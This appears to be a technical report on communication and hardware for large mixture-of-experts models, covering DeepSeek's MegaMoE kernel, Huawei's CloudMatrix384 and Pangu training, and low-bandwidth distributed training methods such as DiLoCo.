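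Sending each server only one copy of a token, as V3 does, reduces traffic between servers. Six experts chosen at random from eight servers are on 4.4 different servers on average, so sending one copy per server removes about a quarter of the traffic. Training also needs less bandwidth per unit of arithmetic if the backward pass sends data in V3's formats, because that pass does twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The average limit over both passes is then 3d, or 9,216 for V4-Pro.

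Even with all these allowances, an H100 or H800 running at 80% of peak during training would need about 1.9 times the bandwidth of one network card. DeepSeek reports that it overlapped nearly all communication with computation when it trained V3 over such cards, but DualPipe also used attention's computation for this overlap, and the processors ran far below their FP8 peak.

Uneven routing does not change the ratio of communication to computation much, because an overloaded accelerator receives more vectors but also has more arithmetic to do. The other accelerators wait for it to finish. Other traffic, such as cache transfers, can change the ratio because it may use the same connections as the expert exchanges.

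Communication can still take up most of the inference time. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated V4-Flash inference in 192 configurations and found that communication took an average of 526 milliseconds, while computation took 24. The simulation adds the two times, assuming no overlap, but even perfect overlap would have cut the average total by less than 5%.

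### One kernel for the whole layer

Meeting the condition hides the traffic only if the software also keeps the links and the processor busy at the same time. An MoE layer normally runs as several kernels, which are programs on the accelerator's processor, and each starts only after the previous one finishes.

DeepSeek put dispatch, both stages of expert computation and combine into one kernel, called MegaMoE. It divides the experts into small groups called waves. The processor starts on a wave once all its tokens have arrived. Meanwhile, the links bring in tokens for the next wave and return results from experts that have finished. Computation overlaps with every transfer except the first arrivals and the last results.

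Dividing the work this finely requires many small messages, so during dispatch each accelerator reads the vectors it needs from the others' memory. If the senders pushed the vectors instead, they would have to notify the receiver each time, and DeepSeek found these notifications too slow.

DeepSeek tested the method on Nvidia GPUs and Huawei Ascend chips. It reports speed-ups of 1.50 to 1.73 times for general inference and up to 1.96 times for work that needs fast answers. One example is reinforcement learning, where a few long answers often continue after the rest of a batch has finished. DeepSeek compared the kernel with unnamed "strong non-fused baselines" and did not give separate results for Nvidia and Huawei chips.

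Overlap alone can at most double the speed, and only when communication and computation take equally long, so a speed-up of 1.96 times is close to the maximum. DeepSeek calculates a theoretical speed-up of 1.92 times for V4-Flash. Shan and colleagues infer that an ordinary implementation must spend nearly half its time on the two exchanges.

Ding and colleagues, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Alibaba, independently tested an adapted version of MegaMoE on the H20 and H800. They ran single layers with the expert dimensions of 103 published models, using FP8 arithmetic on up to eight accelerators. Their software, which chooses a method for each case, was on average only 2–3% faster than always using MegaMoE. On H800s, however, the chosen method was more than 5% faster than MegaMoE in almost a quarter of cases.

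On H20s, the chosen method ran single layers 1.86 times as fast as DeepSeek's older communication library, DeepEP, used without overlap. Overlapping communication with computation probably accounts for only part of this gain, because with experts as wide as V4-Pro's, exchanges over the H20's NVLink take about a tenth as long as the arithmetic. Using a single kernel also avoids the delays of starting several kernels and waiting for each to finish.

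The gains were smaller for whole models, which also spend time on attention. In five tests of models with 30 to 235 billion parameters on a server with eight H20s, choosing the best method raised throughput over DeepEP by 10% on average and 32% at most.

DeepSeek first published the code only for Nvidia chips. Shan and Patel (2026) report in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that on 30 September 2026 DeepSeek released Ascend versions of DeepEP and of DeepGEMM, the library that contains MegaMoE. The Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads has written its own version of MegaMoE, which is limited to eight chips in one server, according to Moore Threads' *Mega MoE*. AMD's *Mega MoE* describes a version for training that uses two kernels.

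DeepSeek still uses MegaMoE in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, but faster designs have appeared. *GC-MoE* (2026) was faster than MegaMoE at all 54 points tested on H20s and B300s. With V4.1-Flash's shared and routed experts on B300s, it was 11.5% faster on average.

### Other ways to overlap

ByteDance's *Comet* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025) had already combined communication and expert computation. In its measurements of several popular MoE models on eight H800s, communication took 47% of the forward pass on average.

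Links deliver single tokens, but processors multiply efficiently only in blocks of, for example, 128 tokens. Comet therefore sorts the tokens by where they come from, so the processor can start with blocks of tokens that are already on the accelerator while the others are in transit. In the second expert multiplication, the processor computes the first columns of the output for all experts, then adds up and sends those columns while it calculates the rest. If it finished one expert at a time, it would have to wait for the last expert before it could add up the results.

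Comet ran typical MoE layers 1.96 times as fast as earlier systems and whole models 1.71 times as fast. It overlaps dispatch with the first multiplication and combine with the second, but unlike in MegaMoE, all experts must finish the first multiplication before any can start the second.

ByteDance's training system, described in *MegaScale-MoE*, reached up to 1.88 times the MFU of Nvidia's Megatron-LM when training a 352-billion-parameter model on 1,440 Hopper GPUs. This figure doesn't measure the effect of overlapping communication with computation alone, because ByteDance also reduced the amount of data sent.

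Unlike these methods, a shortcut-connected MoE changes the model itself, reordering its calculations so that more of them can overlap with communication. Normally, dispatch cannot start until the preceding part of the model has finished, because the experts need its output. In *Shortcut-connected Expert Parallelism for Accelerating Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), the routed experts instead receive an earlier version of the token's vector. The exchange can then begin sooner, while the processor works on layers that don't depend on the experts' results.

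Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, uses this design in its LongCat-Flash model. A dense feed-forward layer runs during dispatch and combine, which gives the links much more time to move data than a single shared expert would. In the formula above, the dense layer increases s. In V4-Pro, a dense layer 18,432 wide would add as much to the limit as the routed experts, though it would also add arithmetic.

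The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) finds that the shortcut does not reduce quality. It puts the theoretical time per output token at nearly half that of models such as V3. LongCat-Flash can overlap communication with computation using a single batch, instead of the two micro-batches V3 needs. The shortcut cannot hide an exchange that takes longer than the computation that overlaps with it, and a developer has to choose it before training.

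### Routing without a server limit

V4's router can choose experts on any number of servers, whereas V3's was limited to four. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the company removed this limit and, to keep training efficient, "carefully" redesigned how it divides the model. It doesn't explain why the company removed the limit, and its description of the training software doesn't cover how the experts are spread over servers.

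V3's limit of four servers per token had probably become less useful by V4, for two reasons. First, V4 uses six routed experts per token instead of eight. If the experts are spread across eight servers, a token reaches 4.4 servers on average without the limit, only about 10% more than four. Second, V4-Pro's experts do 1.5 times as much arithmetic per vector as V3's, which leaves more time for sending. The second reason does not apply to V4-Flash, whose experts are as wide as V3's.

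DeepSeek has not published a comparison of V4 with and without the limit, so it's unclear how much quality V3 lost to its slow network, or whether V4 would train more efficiently with the limit.

### When faster links stop helping

DeepSeek advises chipmakers to aim for the balance point instead of increasing bandwidth unconditionally. It argues that once a link can hide the expert traffic, using more chip area for bandwidth brings diminishing returns.

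A year earlier, Zhao and colleagues had argued for faster links, calculating that they would raise V3's maximum speed from 67 to about 1,200 tokens per second for each user. The two positions are compatible. Links can keep up with V3 only if the chip performs no more than 4,096 operations per byte of link bandwidth. An H800 with one network card exceeds that limit almost tenfold, so faster links would help greatly. Even a GB200 using NVLink exceeds it by about a third, but the same chip is just within V4-Pro's limit, which is higher because the model's experts are wider.

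Faster links can also help a chip that already meets the condition. Shan and colleagues found that GB300 racks served V4-Pro better than eight-GPU B200 or B300 servers, mainly because operators can spread the experts across many GPUs in a rack without using slower network cards. The condition does not cover the bandwidth needed for tensor parallelism and cache transfers.

Software can extend the overlap of calculation and communication across servers, but it can't remove the shortage of network bandwidth. *mKernel* (2026) describes kernels that combine calculation with network transfers. For one step of tensor parallelism, the kernels start the transfers between servers first and send each piece of data only once to each server. This step ran up to 1.41 times as fast as it did with separate calculation and communication libraries.

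DeepSeek also asks chipmakers for more power. A fused kernel uses the processor, memory and links heavily at the same time, so the chip may slow down to stay within its power limit. *Joule is FLOP* (2026) found this effect when running V4-Pro's experts on eight B200s. A more energy-efficient kernel was up to 5.17% faster than DeepSeek's, almost entirely because the chips could run at a higher clock speed. With the largest batches of real text, the two kernels took nearly the same number of clock cycles.

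Faster arithmetic also increases the bandwidth needed to hide the exchanges. By June 2026, SemiAnalysis was testing V4-Pro on GB300s with a version of MegaMoE that uses FP4 for both the weights and the token vectors. A GB300 multiplies FP4 numbers about three times as fast as a GB200 multiplies FP8, but its NVLink is no faster, so its ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth rises to about 16,700 operations per byte. Dispatching in FP4 would raise V4-Pro's limit only to about 7,400. When arithmetic limits the experts' speed, as in prefill, the GB300 would therefore need more than twice its NVLink bandwidth to hide the exchanges.

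## Huawei's answer of weaker chips and more links

DeepSeek changed its models and software to send less data over slow links. Huawei instead uses fast links to connect hundreds or thousands of its Ascend accelerators and runs them as one machine, because each accelerator is slower at arithmetic than Nvidia's best.

### 384 accelerators on one network

CloudMatrix384 contains 384 Ascend 910 accelerators, in a version often called the 910C, and 192 general-purpose processors (CPUs). Each accelerator has two processor dies in one package. Zuo and colleagues describe 48 servers, each with eight accelerators, four CPUs and seven switch chips. The seven switch chips in a server each belong to a different sub-network, and each links to all 16 second-layer switches in its sub-network. Each second-layer switch has 48 ports, one for every server. In total, there are 336 switch chips in the servers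 and 112 in the second layer.

The second layer has enough bandwidth for every server to send data at full speed. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, and that the delay is less than a microsecond longer. An accelerator can therefore send about 392 GB/s to any part of the system, while an H800 is limited to 50 GB/s outside its own server. Traffic between CloudMatrix384 systems uses a separate, slower network.

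The system fills 16 racks, four of which hold only switches, and spans too great a distance for fast electrical links. 陶 (2026), in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, puts the practical reach of Nvidia's electrical NVLink at about one metre. Huawei uses optical links, which work over longer distances but need a transceiver at each end to convert between electrical signals and light.

### Pooled memory and one expert per die

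The same network connects the CPUs' main memory into a single pool. In a conventional cluster, an accelerator can load a stored KV cache from its own server at about 256 GB/s, but from another server at only about 25 GB/s. Operators therefore tend to send a returning conversation to the server that holds its cache, even if that server is busy. On CloudMatrix384, any accelerator can load any cache at the same speed, so the software can send the conversation to any free accelerator.

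The pool also saves memory when several groups of accelerators serve the same model. Eight groups can share one copy of a 671 GB model in main memory instead of keeping eight. Zuo and colleagues estimate that loading the model from cloud storage into all eight groups takes about 320 seconds with a shared copy, compared with 2,560 seconds if each group fetches its own.

Huawei decodes with DeepSeek-R1 on 160 accelerators, each with two dies, and places one expert on each of the 320 dies. These are the 256 routed experts, 32 extra copies of heavily used ones, and 32 copies of the shared expert. DeepSeek places three experts on each H800 in its own decode groups.

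Such a wide group sends many small messages, and the Ascend's usual transfer engine takes too long to start each one. Huawei's software instead has the processor write directly into another accelerator's memory. It converts token vectors to INT8 before dispatch and returns the experts' results in BF16. Every die permanently reserves 645 MB for incoming data so that memory doesn't have to be allocated during each exchange.

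The fast network greatly reduces communication time. With 96 tokens per die, dispatch and combine for all 61 layers would take about 6 milliseconds at the links' full speed, compared with about 46 milliseconds if each accelerator had only a 50 GB/s network card. A whole decoding pass takes about 84 milliseconds.

### Serving speed compared with the H800

Zuo and colleagues compare their results with two sets of figures that DeepSeek published for H800s. One set is averaged over a day of real traffic, and the other comes from a profiling test.

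| System | Prefill (tokens/s per accelerator) | Prefill per TFLOP/s | Decode (tokens/s per accelerator) | Decode per TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix384 | 5,655 | 3.76 | 1,943 | 1.29 |
| CloudMatrix384, perfectly balanced experts (projected) | 6,688 | 4.45 | – | – |
| H800, real traffic | 4,026 | 2.03 | 1,850 | 0.93 |
| H800, profiling test | 7,839 | 3.96 | 2,325 | 1.17 |

The profiling test is the fairer comparison because both sides used prompts or caches of 4,096 tokens. An Ascend 910 decoded 16% fewer tokens per second than an H800, but 10% more per unit of peak arithmetic speed. In prefill, the Ascend 910 leads by that measure only if the experts are perfectly balanced, a case Huawei projected but did not achieve.

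Several other conditions limit the comparison. Huawei ran the model in INT8, although it found accuracy comparable to DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks. Its decode result assumes that the model accepts 70% of the tokens it drafts. Huawei also used 96 conversations per accelerator, compared with 128 in DeepSeek's test.

Dividing throughput by arithmetic speed also favours the Ascend in decode, but decode depends more on memory bandwidth. Per TB/s of memory bandwidth, the Ascend produced about 610 tokens per second and the H800 about 690. The results therefore show that Huawei's network and software can keep a large group of Ascends busy, but not that Ascends use their memory bandwidth better than H800s.

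Generating answers faster for each user sharply reduces the system's total throughput. When each user received about 20 tokens per second, an accelerator produced 1,943 tokens per second in total. At 67 per user, it could serve only eight conversations at once and produced 538.

### Power, memory and optical parts

The table compares CloudMatrix384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators. Each total except power is the per-accelerator figure given earlier multiplied by the number of accelerators.

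| | CloudMatrix384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Peak BF16 (PFLOP/s) | 288 | 180 | 1.6 |
| Memory capacity (TB) | 49 | 13 | 3.7 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 | 2.1 |
| Scale-up bandwidth, all accelerators (TB/s) | 151 | 65 | 2.3 |
| Power (kW) | about 560 | about 140 | 4 |

The 560 kW figure comes from Heise's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*. The ratio of four comes from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, which reports an analysis by SemiAnalysis. Tom's Hardware puts Huawei's performance per watt at 2.3 times lower than Nvidia's, while the SemiAnalysis article, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025), gives a factor of 2.6. The table implies a per-watt disadvantage of about 2.5 times for arithmetic and about 1.9 times for memory bandwidth.

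The optical network needs 6,912 transceivers, or 18 per accelerator. Patel and colleagues count 14 per accelerator, probably because they leave out the slower network between systems.

Once DeepSeek published its communication software, other developers could copy it at almost no cost, but every additional CloudMatrix384 needs another 49 TB of HBM, 448 switch chips, thousands of transceivers and over half a megawatt of power. Huawei said in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 systems of this generation, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If all are full-sized, they contain 384,000 accelerators and would draw about 560 MW at full load.

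Even CloudMatrix384's large memory can run short. *ASAP* (2026), which runs DeepSeek-V3.2's prefill on this system, limits sequences to 8,000 tokens per device because the attention devices also have to store the KV cache.

### Choosing Pangu Ultra MoE by simulation

Huawei has also trained large models on Ascend chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a model with 718 billion total and 39 billion active parameters. Huawei used a simulator to find dimensions for the model that would suit the older Ascend 910B.

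The designers first chose the number of experts by training small models. Models with 256 experts had a clearly lower loss than those with 64 or 128, while 512 experts reduced it little further. They then simulated about 10,000 combinations of layers, vector lengths, experts and other settings. For each one, the simulator estimated how long the calculations, memory accesses and transfers would take under different ways of dividing the model. It later predicted 15.5 seconds for a training step that took 17.2, partly because it assumed perfect overlap and evenly divided work.

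The best candidate had 61 layers and vectors of 7,680 numbers. Training would have been almost 15% slower with 66 layers. Huawei says longer vectors suit Ascends because they increase arithmetic more than data movement, and Ascends have a lot of arithmetic speed relative to their memory and link bandwidth. The designers also preferred dimensions divisible by 256, because the Ascend's matrix unit multiplies blocks of 16 × 16 numbers and these dimensions still divide evenly into blocks after the software splits a matrix across accelerators.

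The simulation's winning model was similar to V3. One of the eight best candidates had V3's dimensions and differed from the winner only in having slightly shorter vectors.

Huawei's training setup differed more from DeepSeek's. Huawei used tensor parallelism across the eight accelerators in each server, while DeepSeek had avoided tensor parallelism on H800s. Huawei also spread each layer's experts over four servers. Each server sends every token to the other three, where the accelerators pick out the tokens their experts need. This takes three copies per token instead of up to eight. DeepSeek had also limited each token to four servers, but Huawei's router can choose any experts because all of the layer's experts are on the same four servers.

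Huawei rejected DualPipe because the схedule needs a second copy of the weights. It used a different schedule that ran 95% of communication during computation. Together with other changes, this raised model FLOPs utilization (MFU) from 18.9% on about 4,000 accelerators to 30.0% on about 6,000. The values in the MFU column below were calculated by applying Huawei's relative gains to the 18.9%.

| Change, in order | MFU after the change | Gain from this change |
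|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 18.9% | – |
| Selective recomputation, and moving some activations to main memory | 21.9% | 16% |
| Overlapping communication with computation | 24.3% | 11% |
| Reducing delays caused by the CPUs | 28.2% | 16% |
| Combining operations into fewer kernels | 30.0% | 6% |

The CPUs mattered more than the overlap. They issue work to the accelerators, and if one server's CPUs fall behind, the others have to wait. Huawei removed some of the points where servers wait for each other and tied tasks to particular CPU cores. It also moved experts between accelerators during training to even out the load. It credits this with a 10% relative gain in MFU but does not list that gain separately.

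The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens per second, or about 240 per accelerator. An H800 processed 1,540 tokens per second when training V3, which has slightly fewer active parameters and did most of its matrix arithmetic in FP8. Huawei's approach therefore needed about six times as many accelerators for the same training speed. In Huawei's own tests, the finished model performed about as well as DeepSeek-R1, scoring 83.5% on MMLU-Pro compared with R1's 84.0%.

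### Equal work for every accelerator

For a smaller model, Huawei changed the router to prevent uneven loads between accelerators. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) describes the model, which has 72 billion total parameters and 16.5 billion active ones. It divides 64 experts into eight groups, and each token uses the highest-scoring expert from each group. If each accelerator holds one group, all eight receive the same number of tokens. Ordinary routing would almost certainly produce some imbalance with a batch of 16 tokens.

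The restriction leaves the router about 17 million possible sets of experts, compared with 4.4 billion if it could choose any eight. Load can still vary between experts in the same group, so Huawei adds a penalty for uneven load during training.

Huawei trained the model on 13 trillion tokens with about 4,000 accelerators, each with a 16-bit peak of 256 TFLOP/s. Grouping reduced the differences in running time between accelerators by more than half. MFU rose by 35% relative to the starting point, but this figure also includes the effects of a new way of dividing the model, more overlap and combined kernels. Because the model is smaller than Pangu Ultra MoE, Huawei could spread its experts over just two servers and store activations that it had to recompute or move for the larger model.

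### Larger systems and outside developers

Huawei's next generation connects more accelerators. In July 2026 the company exhibited an Atlas 950 SuperPoD with 1,024 Ascend 950s, and the design can scale to 8,192. 陶 gives the exhibited system's FP8 speed as 1 EFLOP/s, or about 1 PFLOP/s per accelerator, which is a fifth of a GB200's speed. The system needs somewhat fewer optical transceivers because it uses electrical links within each cabinet of 64 accelerators and optical links only between cabinets.

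Huawei began selling cloud access to Ascend 950 clusters in China on 30 September and abroad on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei says the service can sustain training for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes.

Huawei plans a system for 2027 with 4,096 Ascend 960s and one petabyte of HBM, about 20 times as much as CloudMatrix384. It intends to replace 40,000 optical modules with 5,500 units of its own that sit close to the processors. Huawei says this saves more than 550 kW, roughly what a CloudMatrix384 consumes.

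China Telecom, a state-owned telecoms company, has published the most detailed account of training by an Ascend customer. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes a model with 285 billion total and 17 billion active parameters, pre-trained on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. China Telecom's engineers compared a 60-layer design with narrow experts to a 45-layer design with wider ones. According to 量子位's *8192张昇腾训出285B大模型！权重开源，32页训练手册全公开* (2026), the 45-layer design trained about 10% faster because it kept the matrix units busier and needed fewer vector operations, which the 910C runs more slowly.

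The fast links also let China Telecom stop using pipeline parallelism. Its software instead divides the weights as in ZeRO's last stage, but only among the accelerators of one supernode, Huawei's term for a system such as CloudMatrix384. Each supernode has its own full copy, so only gradient updates cross the slower network between supernodes. The change made training 16.1% faster. An eight-accelerator server would be too small to hold a full copy, but even at 16 bytes per parameter, the 285-billion-parameter model needs 4.6 TB, less than a tenth of the HBM in a full CloudMatrix384.

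China Telecom's team said in a livestream co-hosted by 量子位 that its first attempts reached 60% of the performance of Nvidia hardware with equal arithmetic speed, and that tuning raised training efficiency to 93%. These figures do not come from an outside test. The finished model came third for both coding and agent tasks in SuperCLUE's independent November 2026 rankings.

Other claims are harder to assess. The Shenzhen government said a Huawei-led team had used 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to update all the weights of a DeepSeek model in post-training, according to James's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (2026). Post-training usually takes much less computation than pre-training. Unnamed industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) say DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model on Ascends.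 Accounts differ on which chips DeepSeek used for V4-Flash.

### Problems with chips, links and software

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips and returned to Nvidia chips for training. Its sources blamed unstable operation, slower links between chips and weaker software. Almost a year later, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) still described Chinese chipmakers as successful in inference but struggling with training.

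Software also causes problems in inference. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) examines vLLM-Ascend, which adapts the serving program vLLM to Huawei's chips. vLLM-Ascend supports only some of the features that vLLM has on Nvidia chips, and these vary by version. Its developers have to rewrite large parts of vLLM and keep up with changes to the original. Huawei is trying to make such work easier by publishing more of its own code, including the training software for its openPangu-2.0 models, as TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026) reports.

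China Telecom's engineers told 量子位 that moving to Huawei's software meant reproducing years of work that researchers had done on Nvidia's. When they trained a trillion-parameter model, it reached a lower loss than the 285-billion-parameter model but did worse in evaluations. The team traced this to small numerical differences between the training and inference software, which had not visibly harmed the smaller model. They had to align the calculations layer by layer.

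## Training across slow links between sites

Huawei's systems depend on fast links over short distances. Accelerators in different cities or countries may have to share an ordinary connection of 1 gigabit per second (Gb/s), or 0.125 GB/s. A single H800's network card is 400 times as fast.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that spread a training run over their own distant data centres from communities that pool accelerators over the internet. Most of these projects use data parallelism, with a full copy of the model at each site.

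Suppose two sites train a 10-billion-parameter model this way. The gradients take up 20 GB in BF16, and each site has to send that much after every training step. With more sites, the traffic per site approaches 40 GB. Sending 20 GB at 1 Gb/s takes 160 seconds, whereas the computation for one step takes about 0.8 seconds in simulations from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025). The accelerators would therefore be idle more than 99% of the time. Even 4-bit gradients would take 40 seconds to send.

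### Many local steps per exchange

Google DeepMind's DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication") exchanges data much less often. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe this cycle:

1. Every group of accelerators starts with the same weights.
2. Each group trains on its own data for several hundred steps, using a version of Adam.
3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the starting weights, and the groups average these differences.
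4. A second optimiser, called the outer optimiser, uses the average difference to update the starting weights. All groups continue from the result.

The outer optimiser treats the average difference Δ as if it were a gradient. It also keeps a running total m, called momentum, which carries over from one exchange to the next:

new m = 0.9 × old m + Δ

new weights = starting weights − η × (Δ + 0.9 × new m)

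Here η is the outer learning rate, and 0.9 is a typical momentum setting. Without momentum and with η = 1, the update would average the groups' weights. Momentum moves the model further when successive differences point the same way.

With 500 local steps, the two sites in the example compute for 400 seconds and then spend 160 seconds exchanging differences in BF16, so the accelerators are busy 71% of the time. The cycle takes just over 9 minutes, while 500 steps of ordinary data parallelism take more than 22 hours.

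The groups' weights drift apart between exchanges, so this is not the same calculation as ordinary training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model using eight groups and 500 local steps. DiLoCo reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for data parallelism on the same amount of data. Training on that amount in smaller batches, with eight times as many updates, reached 14.72 but took eight times as long, so the data-parallel baseline lost some quality because of its large batches. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised DiLoCo's perplexity by 2.9%.

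### Sending the model in parts

DiLoCo still sends the whole model at once, while the accelerators wait. Streaming DiLoCo, described by Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, makes three changes:

- **Fragments.** The groups exchange three layers at a time, each set on its own schedule. This doesn't reduce total traffic, but in a 24-layer model it cuts the peak by a factor of eight.
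- **Overlap.** Training continues while a fragment is in transit. By the time the update arrives, each group has changed its own copy of those layers, so the software mixes the two versions.
- **Four-bit differences.** Each number has a sign and a three-bit exponent, so it can only be a power of two. The groups add up the numbers in 32 bits.

In the 10-billion-parameter example, the differences now take up 5 GB, which a 1 Gb/s link can send in 40 seconds. 100 local steps take 80 seconds to compute, so the transfer can finish in that time. If the model has 48 layers, each of its 16 fragments takes about 2.5 seconds to send, which is roughly the length of three training steps. In tests on a 500-million-parameter model, overlaps of up to ten steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%. The researchers recommend overlapping by no more than five steps.

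Streaming DiLoCo also trained a one-billion-parameter model on 250 billion tokens in two groups. It matched the loss of data parallelism while sending 400 times less data. At 1 Gb/s, the estimated training time was 8.75 hours, compared with 1,097 hours for data parallelism.

The overlap may not work well by itself. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports two attempts to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a five-step overlap but without splitting the model into fragments. Both diverged, after about 500 and 900 steps, which suggests that exchanging the model in fragments helps keep training stable. The paper also finds that a five-step overlap saves almost no time at the low bandwidths it targets.

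### Loss with more groups and larger models

Charles and colleagues compared DiLoCo with data parallelism on models from 35 million to 10 billion parameters. They trained all but the smallest on about 20 tokens per parameter, with 30 local steps between exchanges. They tuned the settings separately for each method up to 2.4 billion parameters and used predicted settings for the two largest models.

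| Parameters | Data-parallel loss | Two groups | Four groups | Eight groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | 2.224 | −0.18% | +0.18% | – |
| 10 billion | 2.090 | −0.19% | +0.29% | – |

Splitting the accelerators into more groups raises DiLoCo's loss, but the increase is smaller for larger models. With two groups, DiLoCo reaches a lower loss than data parallelism. This advantage comes from the outer optimiser rather than the split, since at 10 billion parameters DiLoCo reached the same loss with one group as with two. With four groups, the loss was almost 0.5% higher than with one.

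It is uncertain whether the penalty disappears in much larger models. Charles and colleagues fitted curves to the smaller models, which imply that four groups should overtake data parallelism at roughly 4 billion parameters, but four groups were still behind at 10 billion.

### Training over the internet

The company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on one trillion tokens. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes up to 14 servers on three continents, each with eight H100s, connected at 0.5 to 4 Gb/s. The servers trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges and sent the changes in their weights in 8 bits. Each exchange took 1 to 7 minutes, depending on the servers' locations. The accelerators spent 96% of the time computing when all servers were in the United States and 83% when they were on several continents.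 The MFU was 36–41%, close to what DeepSeek reported for V3 in a single cluster, although V3 is a much larger MoE model.

Connection speeds changed unpredictably, so the software kept measuring them and rearranged the ring of servers to avoid the slowest links. When a new server joined, the others paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the model.

A larger run followed in 2026, when Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues trained a dense 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. In *Covenant-72B* (2026), they call it the largest run of its kind in both model size and computation. Up to 20 participants took part at a time, each with at least eight B200 GPUs, and anyone with suitable hardware could join. To detect useless or dishonest contributions, the software checked whether a participant's update reduced the loss on small samples of data.

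Participants exchanged updates after every 30 local steps. They sent only the 64 largest differences from each block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, and added the rest to later updates. Sending all 4,096 differences at 32 bits each would have taken 146 times as many bits. Each cycle consisted of 20 minutes of computation and 70 seconds of communication, so the accelerators were computing 94.5% of the time.

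The stated connection speeds do not fit the 70-second exchange time. At this compression, each participant uploads about 2 GB and downloads nearly 40 GB per exchange. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 110 Mb/s for uploads and 500 Mb/s for downloads, at which the exchange would take about 12 minutes. The 70 seconds would roughly fit if the limits were in megabytes per second, which is eight times as fast.

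| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Where trained | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Internet | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Internet | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Internet | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | One cluster | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | One cluster | 65.6% |

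Covenant-72B is the only one of the three internet-trained models that comes close to the two models trained in one cluster. It scored slightly higher than both on MMLU but lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Differences in training data could explain either result. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so a model that matches it is still far behind current ones. Consilience, from Nous Research, used a different method that exchanges compressed updates at every step. It scored no better than guessing on a test with four options per question.

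### Google DeepMind's trials

DiLoCo groups normally have to wait for each other at every exchange, so one slow or broken group delays the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a Google version that removes this requirement. Each group trains at its own pace and sends fragments to a central program, which can update the shared weights with a contribution from just one group. The program waits briefly for others if there is time, and counts contributions more heavily from groups that have processed more tokens.

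In a test with two generations of Google's chips, the brief wait raised the average score on text benchmarks from 51.4 to 55.3. Making every group wait for all the others gave a score of 54.4 but left the accelerators idle 16% of the time.

With eight groups, the method performed about as well as data parallelism for dense models of up to 9 billion parameters and for MoE models with up to 3.8 billion active parameters. In Google's simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, the method used 88% of the available computing time for useful work, compared with 58% for data parallelism that can continue with fewer chips. The 27% shown for data parallelism in a chart in Google's announcement is for a version that cannot continue with fewer chips.

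In the announcement *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard (2026) reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over connections of 2–5 Gb/s. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. He says Google is "exploring" such methods but does not say it has used them for a released frontier model.

Companies have trained large models across several buildings using ordinary data parallelism. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby data-centre buildings this way. Nvidia tested a similar approach with a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 km apart.

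### What each site still needs

DiLoCo reduces only the traffic between copies of the model. Each group must still hold a full copy, plus its gradients and optimiser state. For V3, at the 14 bytes per parameter that DeepSeek used, the copy, gradients and optimiser state would take the memory of 118 H800s, not counting activations. DiLoCo also stores a starting value and a momentum value for each weight, though these can stay in a server's main memory between exchanges.

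Accelerators within a group still need fast links to split the model among them. Expert parallelism is especially hard to run over slow links. At 1 Gb/s, one accelerator would take almost 4 seconds per layer to send each of 4,080 tokens to eight experts in BF16.

MoE models also make the exchanges between groups larger, because the groups must send the differences for all the experts. One exchange of V3's 671 billion parameters between two sites takes 3 hours at 1 Gb/s in BF16, slightly longer than 500 steps take on a cluster like DeepSeek's. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would need about the same arithmetic, but an exchange would take only 10 minutes.

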